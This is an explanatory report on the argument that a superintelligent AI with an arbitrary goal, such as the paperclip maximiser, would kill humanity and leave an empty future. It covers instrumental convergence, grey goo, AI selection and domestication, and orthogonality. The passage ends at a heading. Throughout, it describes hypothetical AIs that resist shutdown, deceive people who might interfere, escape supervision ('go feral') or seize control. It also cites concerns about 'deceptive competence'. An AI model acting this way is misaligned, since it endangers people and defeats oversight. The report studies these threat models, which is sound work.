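# Would AI Replace Humanity with Something Worthless? The Argument about Arbitrary Objectives

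## The scenario and the argument for it

Some people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) expect that an AI more powerful than humanity would kill everyone and then rebuild the world to suit a goal that no human shares. The AI would act without malice. It would need matter and energy to reach its goal, and people would be either in the way or useful as raw material. The result could be busy, technically brilliant machinery spread over many star systems, with almost nothing of value in it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky both described such an AI in 2003. Their example, now called the paperclip maximiser, was a machine that turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips.

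Whether humans die is a separate question from whether anything of value follows them. An AI could kill everyone and then build a civilisation full of thought and enjoyment, or it could leave everyone alive on Earth and fill the rest of the galaxy with junk. A probability estimate therefore means little without a statement of which outcome it refers to.

In this report, a *successor* is an AI, or a population of AIs, that takes over from humanity as the main force shaping the future. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an *instrumental goal* is something it wants as a means to something else, as most people want money. An *arbitrary objective* is a final goal with no reliable connection to what humans value. An *empty future* has almost nothing of value in it, however productive it is. A *value-rich successor* is one whose existence humans would, on reflection,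 consider substantially valuable.

### Two stories about paperclips

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as a mind vastly better than the best human brains in practically every field, and warns against assuming that it would have humanlike motives. It might serve humanity with no wish to rebel, or its sole goal might be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". In Bostrom's story, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing an AI's goal system, and making paperclips becomes its top goal. The AI then turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

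An older version of LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry on an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, describes the steps. An AI of roughly human ability might begin by collecting paperclips, earning money to buy them, or making them. It would also try to make itself more intelligent, because greater intelligence would help it make more paperclips, and each improvement would help it find the next. It would eventually far exceed human intelligence and have similarly advanced manufacturing techniques.

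The AI would never reconsider the project. Bostrom's explanation was that an agent with a clear top goal judges every option by the goal it has at the time. If it wants X and sees that changing itself to want Y would make X less likely, it has a reason not to change. He doubted that this reasoning applies to humans, whose competing drives may not add up to a top goal.

Yudkowsky has since said that he meant the story to be about a failure in which humans try to give an AI one goal, perhaps a sensible one, and its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to them. GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, a later entry from the same wiki, calls this an *inner alignment* failure. Many readers thought instead that somebody had told the AI to make paperclips, and took the lesson to be that you should be careful what you ask for. That would be an *outer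 alignment* failure, in which humans give the AI the wrong goal.

The second story fits the way developers now build AI. Instead of writing a goal into the program, they run the system on tasks, score its behaviour, and repeatedly adjust it to score better. The resulting system behaves well on the training tasks, but many different goals could produce that behaviour, and the one it acquires may have little to do with what its trainers intended. Nobody notices while the AI is weak. Once it can rearrange matter as it likes, it looks for whatever best satisfies its goal, and that might be a tiny molecular shape, or "squiggle", that nobody asked for or thought about. The reason to expect something tiny is that, if each object of the right kind counts for one point, the AI scores highest by making each one as small as it can be while still counting. Yudkowsky treats the small size as a guess that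 the argument doesn't need. The argument would work just as well with giant mechanical clocks, provided that they were worthless even on a very broad view of what has value.

The two stories have the same ending but call for different remedies. Better instructions would have saved the world in the first story, but the second could have happened even with perfect instructions.

Either way, the AI is a *maximiser*: an agent that always takes the option scoring highest on its goal and never counts any amount as enough. The current text of LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, which Yudkowsky edited, defines the paperclip case exactly. The AI's *utility function*, the rule that gives every possible state of the world a number saying how good it is for that agent, adds up the time for which each paperclip exists:

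U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

Here n is the number of paperclips that ever exist, and each t is the number of seconds that one of them lasts. The AI takes the action with the highest expected U among those it has considered. Expected U is the average of U over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The billionth paperclip adds as much to U as the first if it lasts as long. Given a choice between a guaranteed million paperclips and a one-in-a-thousand chance of two billion equally durable ones, this AI takes the gamble, because it yields two million paperclips on average. An AI with limited knowledge still counts as a maximiser if it always prefers the action that it expects to yield more.

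Paperclips are a deliberately silly example, with no emotional associations. GreaterWrong lists other goals that would illustrate the same point. An AI that cared only about eliminating cancer could succeed by vaporising every human. An AI that cared only about proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that remained open until November 2026, might turn all available matter into computers. An AI that pursued smiles, because smiles usually go with happiness, might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Smiles here are a *proxy*, something that resembles the true goal and that the AI pursues instead.

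### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

All of these AIs would start by doing much the same things. The claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival, is called *instrumental convergence*. Bostrom (2012) set out this thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, building on earlier work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) quotes Bostrom as saying that some means help with "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These means include survival, since a destroyed machine can't make paperclips, and keeping the same final goal, for the reason Bostrom gave in 2003. The list usually also includes self-improvement and acquiring resources. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by the philosophers Bales,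 D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), gives the example of an AI that wants only to prove theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or buy more computing. The review adds that the thesis covers many goals but not all, because an agent whose goal was to do nothing would have little use for money. Instrumental convergence is bad for humans because they can switch machines off, they occupy resources, and their bodies are themselves a resource. LessWrong repeats the line that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "and you are made of atoms it can use for something else."

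### Moravec's machine heirs

The idea that machines would replace humanity is older than the paperclip example. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University and one of the idea's best-known exponents, looked forward to it. He published *Mind Children* in 1988. In the extracts on organism.earth's page *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s Mind Children*, he describes a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and human DNA "out of a job". He denied that this meant oblivion. He argued that people already keep much of their culture outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers, and that machines able to maintain, copy and improve themselves could carry it on without us.

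Moravec had reasons to expect that robot minds would resemble ours. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) proposed building them much as evolution built animal minds, adding a few abilities at a time. His robots would learn from internal signals of success and trouble, which an owner could trigger by saying "good" or "bad". Later models would simulate the minds of those around them. A component that raised a trouble signal whenever the simulation showed someone in distress would train the robot to act kindly. Moravec expected the resulting beings to resemble us in some ways and be entirely new in others, and he hoped that people could join them by moving their minds into machines.

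Moravec thought good behaviour would have to be designed in. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he pictured humans in a long, comfortable retirement, living off taxes on robot companies with an elaborate set of laws built into their characters. Accident or malice might still produce a rogue with superhuman intelligence and "unpleasant goals", which he wanted the law-abiding machines to suppress. By his account, humanity would then have "produced a worthy successor". His next book, *Robot* (1999), as quoted by the bookseller Blackwell's, also predicts that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values".

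In the 1994 paper, Moravec's machine heirs work until "coarse physical nature has been converted to fine-grained purposeful thought". This would use up as much of the universe as turning it into paperclips, but the matter would become thought instead. Moravec assumed that the machines would inherit human goals and values along with skills, much as children do from their parents. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument was new because it separated values from skills. They argued that an AI could inherit and improve on every human skill, yet want nothing that any human has ever wanted.

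Moravec has since given up part of this view. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese article about a new interview with him at 77, reports that he had expected advanced AI to consist of modular programs whose functions people had coded. Neural networks, which learn their abilities from data, surprised him. He now thinks that humans cannot fully control them, and he still accepts that humanity will have to make way.

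Others share his view. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a Vox article on people who regard AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it even if that meant human extinction. Torres distinguishes them from people who also want posthumans to take over, but want those posthumans to be transformed versions of ourselves. Moravec expresses both hopes in his writing.

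### Four outcomes

Taking the survival of humans and the value of the future as separate questions gives four possible outcomes.

| | The future is rich in value | The future is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans survive** | People flourish, with or without AIs that flourish beside them | People live on, but what made life worthwhile has gone, or they keep a small corner of a universe full of junk |
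| **Humans die** | Value-rich successors replace us, as Moravec expected | **The outcome at issue:** an AI kills everyone and fills the world with paperclips or squiggles |

Moravec's scenario doesn't fit neatly in the lower left, because his humans retire and fade away, and some become machines, so nobody has to kill anyone. The upper right is similar to Bostrom's "false utopia", a world that we might now judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. The lower right is the bleakest box, and comparisons with grey goo, imagined self-copying nanomachines that consume the living world, belong there.

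### The argument, premise by premise

The argument assumes that at some point an AI, or a population of AIs, becomes more powerful than humanity. Bostrom thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would have no rival and could kill other agents, persuade them or block their interference. Bales and colleagues describe two further routes. Software is easy to copy, so capable AIs could become very numerous and act together. Humans might also hand over power willingly, as when a military puts an AI in charge of its drones. Developers might release dangerous systems under pressure from competitors, or because the systems had seemed safe during development. The assumption is separate from the five premises, because someone can doubt all of this and still agree about what would follow if it happened.

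1. **An intelligent agent can have any goal.** Bostrom's name for this is the *orthogonality thesis*: almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.
2. **Training would give an AI a goal unrelated to human values.** The first premise allows for such an AI. This one predicts it.
3. **The AI would pursue that goal without limit.** It would behave as a maximiser, and would not stop at some satisfactory number of paperclips or weigh the goal against other concerns.
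4. **The world that best satisfies the goal holds almost nothing of value.** Yudkowsky's essay "Value is Fragile" is the usual reference for this step.
5. **Humans would die in the process.** The AI might remove them as a threat, use them as material, or destroy what they live on.

The first four premises lead to an empty future, and the fifth adds that humans would die. Other arguments about AI risk conclude less. Bales and colleagues reconstruct one in which AIs seek power, obtain it and bring about a catastrophe. It doesn't depend on whether the world those AIs create would be worth anything, so a reader could accept it and still expect AIs to be worthy heirs, as Moravec did.

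### What "likely" has to mean

For the whole scenario to come true, every premise has to hold, and the probability of that is a product:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × …

Moderate doubts add up quickly. Five premises at 90% each give a combined probability of 59%, and five at 80% give 33%. If "likely" means more probable than not, the five must average about 87%. These figures all assume that AI has already overtaken humanity. Someone who gives that assumption a probability of 50%, and the five premises together 80%, thinks the outcome is likely if AI takes over but only 40% likely overall.

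The word "given" means that each probability should be estimated as if the premises it depends on were true. Many people think an AI in general would have no reason to kill anyone, but the fifth premise concerns an AI that already has an alien goal and pursues it without limit. They may think such an AI is much more dangerous. If so, multiplying five separate first impressions would make the total too low. It is also odd to assign a probability to the first premise, which is only a claim about what is possible. If true, it removes an obstacle to the outcome but doesn't show that the outcome will happen.

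Weakening one premise can make another harder to support. It is easier to believe that training would leave an AI with a goal somewhat different from ours than with one unrelated to ours. But the fourth premise then becomes the claim that a world shaped by a *somewhat* different goal would be empty, which is harder to show. A fair estimate uses the same wording for the goal in every premise.

The product is the probability of only this one route to this one outcome. An AI could kill humanity and go on to create a rich future, and the future could also turn out empty without a maximiser. Human extinction and an empty future are therefore each at least as probable as the scenario that combines them, and a high estimate for extinction does not by itself support a high estimate for the paperclip scenario.

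## The grey goo comparison: spreading successfully is not the same as having value

The idea of grey goo comes from *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book by the nanotechnology pioneer K. Eric Drexler. He imagined molecule-sized machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves, and warned of what might happen if some could survive in the open as bacteria do. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) reprints a passage in which artificial plants with inedible leaves crowd out real ones, and artificial bacteria spread like blowing pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

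Though the machines need not be grey or gooey, Drexler chose the name "grey goo" to emphasize that machines able to wipe out all life might still be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass, a common lawn weed. They could win every evolutionary contest, he wrote, but that "need not make them valuable". *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) makes the same point with a plague. If a germ killed every mammal, it would have proved fitter than the mammals, but its victory would not be a good thing. Anyone who thinks AIs would deserve the future because they had won it has to explain why the germ would not deserve it for the same reason.

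### How fast goo could eat the world

Robert Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to work out how quickly such machines could consume the living world. He estimated that the smallest plausible one would have about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. If nothing slowed the machines down, their total mass after t seconds would be

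M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass at the start and τ is the copying time. Carbon sets the ceiling. All living things together contain about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of it, and Freitas took a similar figure as the greatest mass that machines built mainly of diamond-like carbon could reach. Growing from one machine to that ceiling means multiplying by about 7 × 10³², which takes 76 copying times. That is 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

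This assumes that every machine always has food within reach. Machines drifting on the wind from a single release point would need about a month to cover the globe, although a million evenly spaced release points would cut that to 40 minutes. Heat is a more serious obstacle. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machine would give off about 100 megajoules, roughly five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. The Earth can get rid of the extra heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only when it is hotter:

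waste heat + sunlight = 4πR² × εσT⁴

Here both terms on the left are rates of heating, R is the Earth's radius, T is its average surface temperature, σ is a physical constant, and ε measures how well the surface radiates. The faster the goo works, the higher T must be. If the final doubling took only about twelve days, the average temperature would reach the boiling point of water. At an average of 27°C, heat would start to slow the goo when it had converted only 0.001% of living matter. The last 17 doublings would then take about seven months, instead of the 20 minutes they would take without the heat problem.

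To keep the warming down to about 4°C, the goo would need roughly 20 months. Freitas thought that even this warming would be close to the level that climate monitoring could detect immediately. Goo slow enough to avoid detection by heat sensors would need many years, and new plant growth might replace some of what it consumed.

Freitas concluded that people would have time to notice and respond if they had prepared. One variant in the paper floats in the air and lives on sunlight and carbon dioxide. It could go from blocking 1% of the sunlight to blocking all of it in about three and a half hours. His remedy for this was a worldwide fleet of defensive nanorobots. He therefore recommended infrared satellites to watch for hot spots, research on defences, and a moratorium on experiments with foraging, self-copying hardware.

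An AI that set out to convert the biosphere would run into the same heat limit if it used similar methods. But early warning from satellites would be much less useful, because the scenario begins with an AI more powerful than humanity, and people might be unable to stop what they detected.

### Goo needs someone to build it

Freitas considered goo highly unlikely to arise purely by accident, because a machine that can digest every kind of living matter is very hard to design. Four years later, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, went further in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (abstract in Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators*, 2004). They argued that manufacturing with nanomachines doesn't require free-living, self-copying machines. It could use tiny tools fixed in place inside a factory that couldn't move around, feed on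 natural resources or mutate. A tool removed from the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket.

The Institute of Physics announced the paper under the headline *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). Drexler complained in his own article, *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), that talk of goo had hampered public debate and distracted people from serious issues such as strategic competition.

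Phoenix pointed out in a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2014) recorded that a factory able to copy itself in a day could still become a billion factories in a month, given the right feedstock. The need for special feedstock would keep the factories from multiplying out of control. Phoenix did not consider goo the main threat from nanotechnology, partly because making it would serve no practical purpose. According to the 2004 abstract, someone could also build goo, but "with great difficulty and little incentive", and weapons are the greater worry.

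Goo therefore needs a builder who has the skill to make it and a reason to do so. Few humans would have such a reason, but an AI with an arbitrary objective might. The 2004 paper makes accidental goo much less plausible, but it doesn't weaken the AI argument, in which an intelligent agent converts the world on purpose.

### What carries over to AI

Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risk, noticed how much the AI scenario owes to grey goo. His forum post *AI safety as Grey Goo in disguise* notes that Yudkowsky worried about goo around 1999, before worrying more about AI. Turchin argued that Yudkowsky's description of the catastrophe hardly changed: nanorobots still eat all living matter, but now they also make paperclips. Yudkowsky certainly knew the earlier debate well, and Freitas thanked him for comments on drafts of the 2000 paper. The similarity doesn't make the AI argument wrong,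 but it is a good reason to check which parts of that argument depend on goo.

The point about value applies equally to AI. Grey goo and a paperclip maximiser would both turn a varied living world into an enormous quantity of one thing, and their success would show only that they were good at spreading.

The comparison fails because goo lacks the intelligence to plan. It copies itself where it finds food and energy, and Freitas did not think it would consume much of the Earth's crust, because ordinary rock contains too little energy to run it. An AI could build power stations, mine other planets and deceive anyone who might interfere. To do that it would need laboratories, mines, computers and transport, and perhaps many copies of itself to run them. Goo produces only more goo, whereas a paperclip maximiser would need a complex civilisation of tools that were not paperclips, at least until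 it ran out of matter to convert. It would therefore be a mistake to judge its world worthless just because goo is.

The grey goo comparison also makes human extinction look more certain than it may be. Turchin argued that an AI that became superintelligent very quickly might be less dangerous than a slower one. The atoms in human bodies would be worth almost nothing to it, and it might keep people alive as something to bargain with if it met other AIs. A slower AI would have to compete with humans for a time, perhaps by war. He compared the two cases to how humans killed the Neanderthals but not ants.

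A reply to the post points out that humans have killed far more ants than they have Neanderthals. Ants survive because they and humans mostly need different things. Goo would need everything humans need, but nobody knows how much an AI's needs would overlap with ours. The claim that an AI would kill everyone therefore needs a separate argument.

### When competition replaces the goal

A population of AIs could produce a worthless future even if none of them wanted one. Suppose the AIs differ, and the ones best at acquiring resources make the most copies of themselves. After enough rounds of copying, nearly all of them will be the kinds that spread best, whatever their other traits. Selection could therefore lead to the same outcome as the arbitrary objective in the paperclip story.

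Bostrom imagined this happening to *uploads*, human minds running as software. They compete for work and can copy themselves at will. An upload that needs to do its accounts buys time on a specialist arithmetic module. Later it hires a language module to express its thoughts, and then an executive module to make its personal decisions. Modules built to a common standard cooperate better and earn more. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient and gradually lose out. Eventually there may be no human-like minds left, only modules and huge assemblies of modules, possibly none of them conscious. Such a society would be rich and technically brilliant, but there would be "nobody there to benefit from it". Bostrom thought a mind running on silicon could matter as much as one made of neurons, so he was not objecting to the machinery itself.

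In his other scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only dull, repetitive work. They have lost humour, love, games, art and friendship because these no longer bring any advantage.

Bostrom argued that although evolution has produced creatures that joke and fall in love, we can't assume it will keep doing so, because our tastes don't match the conditions we now live in. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks, but very few men want to. Average incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations, which is possible only while people reproduce slowly and want few children. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly and drive incomes down to subsistence, leaving little for anything that didn't help them compete.

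Bostrom also considered whether art and play might survive as advertisements, as the peacock's tail does. He doubted it, because uploads wouldn't need to attract mates and could prove their abilities more efficiently by letting an auditor inspect them.

Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" made a broader version of the argument. When rivals compete for one thing, some can get ahead by sacrificing something else they value. The rest have to do the same or lose, so eventually everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each can run a filter for $300 a month, and all of them do well if everybody runs one. But any single owner earns more by switching his filter off, so the lake gets dirty even though every owner wants it clean.

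These arguments show that competition *could* eliminate everything valuable. How likely that is depends on which traits will be advantageous in conditions nobody has seen. Bostrom said there was no strong reason to expect those conditions either to favour his bleak scenarios or to prevent them. Minds roughly like ours might be an efficient way to combine skills. Agents who cared about more than output might also survive by joining the winning alliance early, if advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to their allies.

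Otherwise, he thought, the only escape was a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could tax outsourcing and subsidise worthwhile ways of living, whereas a smaller power that tried this alone would fall behind its rivals. This remedy is uncomfortable for anyone who fears the paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser without rivals would also be a singleton. Concentrating power would protect the future from competition but make it depend entirely on the goals of whoever held that power.

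Competition could also leave the future mostly empty, even if no single maximiser took over and no one was killed. Bostrom pointed out that the agents he cared about might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards nothing. He counted this as a disaster because they could have put the resources to better use.

### Natural selection among AIs

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that selection was already acting on AI. Boudry and Friederich set out his reasoning in *The Selfish Machine?* before criticising it. Hendrycks relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions, under which natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit their parents' advantages. He argued that AI meets these conditions because systems differ, some do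 better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones.

In nature this process tends to produce selfish animals. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when it helps relatives or when others return the favour. Hendrycks doubted that those circumstances would apply to AIs far more capable than humans. He expected the most ruthless AIs to win, and he expected AIs to evolve much faster than any animal because their generations are so short.

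If he is right, AIs could come to want survival and power without reasoning that these would help them achieve some other goal. The philosopher Maarten Boudry considers this the stronger argument for worrying. He points out in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that natural selection has a proven record of making selfish, aggressive creatures and works in software as well as in living things. Instrumental convergence, by contrast, depends on disputed assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected.

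How much selection accomplishes depends on more than whether Lewontin's conditions are met. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky warned against reasoning about evolution without numbers. A mutation that gives a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population, so most such mutations disappear. Complicated adaptations need many such mutations to spread.

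Boudry and Friederich add that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. It is most Darwinian when offspring inherit from a few parents and differ from them only slightly. AI companies borrow ideas from each other and replace whole designs at once, so natural selection has less effect.

These objections weaken Hendrycks's argument more than Bostrom's, because Hendrycks's depends on selection giving AIs new drives. Bostrom's requires only that some existing kinds of agent multiply faster than others, whether those kinds arose by mutation or engineers designed them.

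### Breeding AIs like dogs

Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference from evolution in the wild is that intelligent people do the selecting. Dogs satisfy all of Lewontin's conditions, yet most dogs are friendly because breeders stopped aggressive ones from reproducing. In *The Selfish Machine*, a plain-language summary of the paper, Boudry defines domestication as control over reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates.

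AIs are thoroughly domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 outcompeted its rivals and reproduced. Companies want AIs that are polite and cooperative, and when a chatbot does something alarming, they hurry to retrain it. But some dog breeders wanted aggressive dogs and got them, so this defence depends on what AI companies want as well as on their staying in charge.

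The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels doubt that the arrangement is stable. Boudry quotes and answers their objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* The three researchers point out that farmers select animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect the farmer's ability to control the animal. But developers select AIs for intelligence, and humans stay in control because of their superior intelligence.

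Boudry replies that people have bred chess programs for greater ability for decades. The programs now beat every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. This is good evidence that skill alone doesn't produce a desire for power. It is weaker evidence about control, because a chess program can only play chess. A system that can write software and persuade people would be much harder to contain if it acquired such a desire.

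The three scientists also observe that many AIs have no single breeder. Anyone can download and modify an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published the numbers produced by training. Some users will select for virality, filter evasion or usefulness in attacks. Boudry answers that many breeders with different tastes produced the many breeds of dog, and that such variety makes AIs less likely to all converge on one selfish type. That seems right about AIs in general. But the least careful breeder matters more than the average one, because a wild population could start from a single line of AIs that copied itself without permission.

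Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that AIs already show "deceptive competence", which makes it hard to tell which ones are safe. Boudry thinks it is too early to call this deception, since models trained on human writing will produce deceitful text when the context calls for it. He adds that companies retrain models that behave this way, so deceit currently makes an AI less likely to be continued. But this applies only to deceit that companies catch, and if some goes undetected, retraining could leave them with AIs whose deceit is harder to spot.

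Boudry himself expects domestication to fail somewhere. He finds it plausible that AIs will eventually "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, by accident or because someone deliberately releases them. He also accepts that they would be hard to eradicate, because every imperfect attempt would spare the AIs best at evading it, much as antibiotics spare resistant bacteria.

He disputes that this would be the end of the world. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He notes one exception, that our own ancestors drove several species of large animal to extinction, but he considers it a poor guide because those animals had no intelligent defenders, while humans would have domesticated AIs on their side. Our safety would then depend on the defending AIs staying loyal and keeping up with the feral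 ones. His co-author Friederich is much more worried about AI risk than he is, and in their joint paper they agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs competing without supervision could gravely endanger human societies.

Domestication could also end without any escape. Boudry and Friederich expect intelligent agents to keep directing AI development, but they allow that these agents may later be self-improving AIs. Evolution would then still be deliberate rather than blind, as they say, but the breeder would no longer be human. The comparison with dogs gives no reason to think that an AI breeder would keep selecting for what humans want.

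Even a perfectly obedient population of AIs might not prevent what Bostrom feared. The domestication reply is about selfishness, and his outsourced modules needn't be selfish. Businesses could choose the most productive AI at every step, remain in full control, and still fill the economy with workers that experience nothing. As long as humans owned the proceeds, someone would benefit. That would last only if humans kept their property and political power in an economy that no longer needed their work.

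## Can a highly intelligent agent have any goal at all?

Unlike grey goo, a paperclip maximiser could wonder whether it ought to stop, because it is by definition far more intelligent than any human. The orthogonality thesis is the standard answer to many people's first response, that nothing so clever would devote itself to something so stupid. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. He claims that these are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that nearly every point on the graph represents an agent that could exist. One of his examples is a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

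Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

*The Obliqueness Thesis* (Taylor, 2024) repeats an argument of Yudkowsky's for the claim. Suppose aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them: we would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and search for a plan with a high number. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have to solve the same two problems, and the solutions don't depend on why the paperclips are wanted.

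### Possible, easy or likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three different claims about a superintelligent paperclip maximiser:

- such a mind could exist;
- it would be no harder to build than a benevolent one;
- somebody is likely to build one.

Bostrom's thesis is only that such minds are possible. He adds in a footnote that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of humans. Elsewhere in the paper, he says that a goal like counting sand would be easier to build into an AI than humanlike values. But that is a claim about engineering, and whether it is true depends on how people make AIs.

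Yudkowsky's "strong form" of the thesis concerns difficulty. It holds that combining intelligence with a goal is no harder than the goal itself makes it. Taylor, who used to work at Yudkowsky's research institute, restates this in terms of the length of a computer program:

length of the agent ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant

If this is right, giving a silly goal to a highly intelligent mind is no harder than giving it to a simpler one. Taylor disagrees because some goals can reuse parts the mind already has. A mind that understands the world through certain mathematical structures could take on a goal about those structures with very little additional code.

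*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the claim about possibility and then talk as if they had established the one about likelihood. In a small poll for the post, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose an answer about what is possible. The polls are too small to show how common the confusion is, but they suggest it exists.

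The range of goals an AI could have doesn't tell us which goals it is likely to have, because developers try to choose them, although they may not get the ones they chose. People who think a hostile AI is almost certain often argue that the range of possible goals is vast and only a tiny part of it is compatible with human life. This argument treats building an AI as a random draw from that range.

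Only the claim about possibility is widely accepted. Even *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay attacking the thesis, grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist among all possible minds. The larger argument needs less than Bostrom claims, because it requires only that intelligence be compatible with some goals that would leave the future empty, not with every goal.

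### Knowing what people value

An AI that understood ethics perfectly could explain why cruelty is wrong, predict what any person would regret, and settle disputes that have divided philosophers for centuries. If such an AI could still prefer making paperclips, then an AI's understanding of human values does not guarantee that it shares them.

An AI able to outmanoeuvre humanity would probably understand people very well, since knowing what they love and fear would help it bargain with them or deceive them. It could understand them without caring about them, as a con artist can know what his victim hopes for. An AI that gives excellent moral advice has therefore shown that it knows what people value, but we need other evidence to tell whether it cares.

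*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that modelling social behaviour might be impossible, or much harder, without some genuine sense of social responsibility. Psychopaths seem to be a counterexample, but according to the post they may have weak moral instincts rather than none. The proposal is a guess about how minds work, and the con artist is evidence against it to some extent, because he understands people much more than he cares about them.

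*Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* suggests, more modestly, that even if an arbitrary final goal isn't irrational, reason may still constrain how an agent pursues it. The paperclip ethicist, for example, might keep its promises because it needed people to trust it. But if that were its only reason, it would stop when it no longer needed their trust.

### Would it question its own goal?

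In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the case for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. People who predict that AI will escape human control mean general intelligence, like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence but deny that an agent with only that kind of intelligence could threaten humanity's existence.

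A chess program only evaluates moves on the board, so it won't seize the power grid to improve its play. An AI that considered doing so would be reasoning about more than chess. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also ask whether winning matters. An adult playing chess with a small child can ask that, and may decide to lose.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary superintelligent player of the board game Go. People who warn about AI expect this player to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to assume that the player would realise the first two things but not the third.

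The mathematician Olle Häggström answered them the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He says that the AI could consider all of these thoughts, but that intelligence also involves rejecting false ones. Suppose it considers whether killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If utility means Go victories, the answer is no, because "other things being equal" means that the number of victories stays the same. If utility means pleasure minus suffering, the AI can agree that the killing would reduce it, but Häggström imagines it responding, "Yes, but so what, I care about winning Go games".

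He thinks reflection on final goals would usually end the same way, for the reason Bostrom gave in 2003. An AI wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead of making paperclips would still judge both options by how many paperclips they produce.

There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will smash it and any paperclips the captor comes across. If it obeys, its captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser rewrites its own goal because it calculates that obeying will lead to more paperclips.

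The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than office supplies. Häggström replied that a machine that changed its goal for this reason would never have been a true paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later admitted that this argument was partly circular, because it assumes that a final goal can stay fixed in a highly intelligent mind, which is the point in dispute.

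Humans revise their goals, as Müller and Cannon say, but Häggström thinks this is because we don't know what our final goals are, if we have any. An AI with motives as muddled as ours might revise its goals too.

Müller and Cannon also discuss agents like the paperclip ethicist, which have moral insight but no moral motivation. They don't rule such agents out, but they think anyone whose argument relies on one must first show that it is possible.

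### Would moral truth move it?

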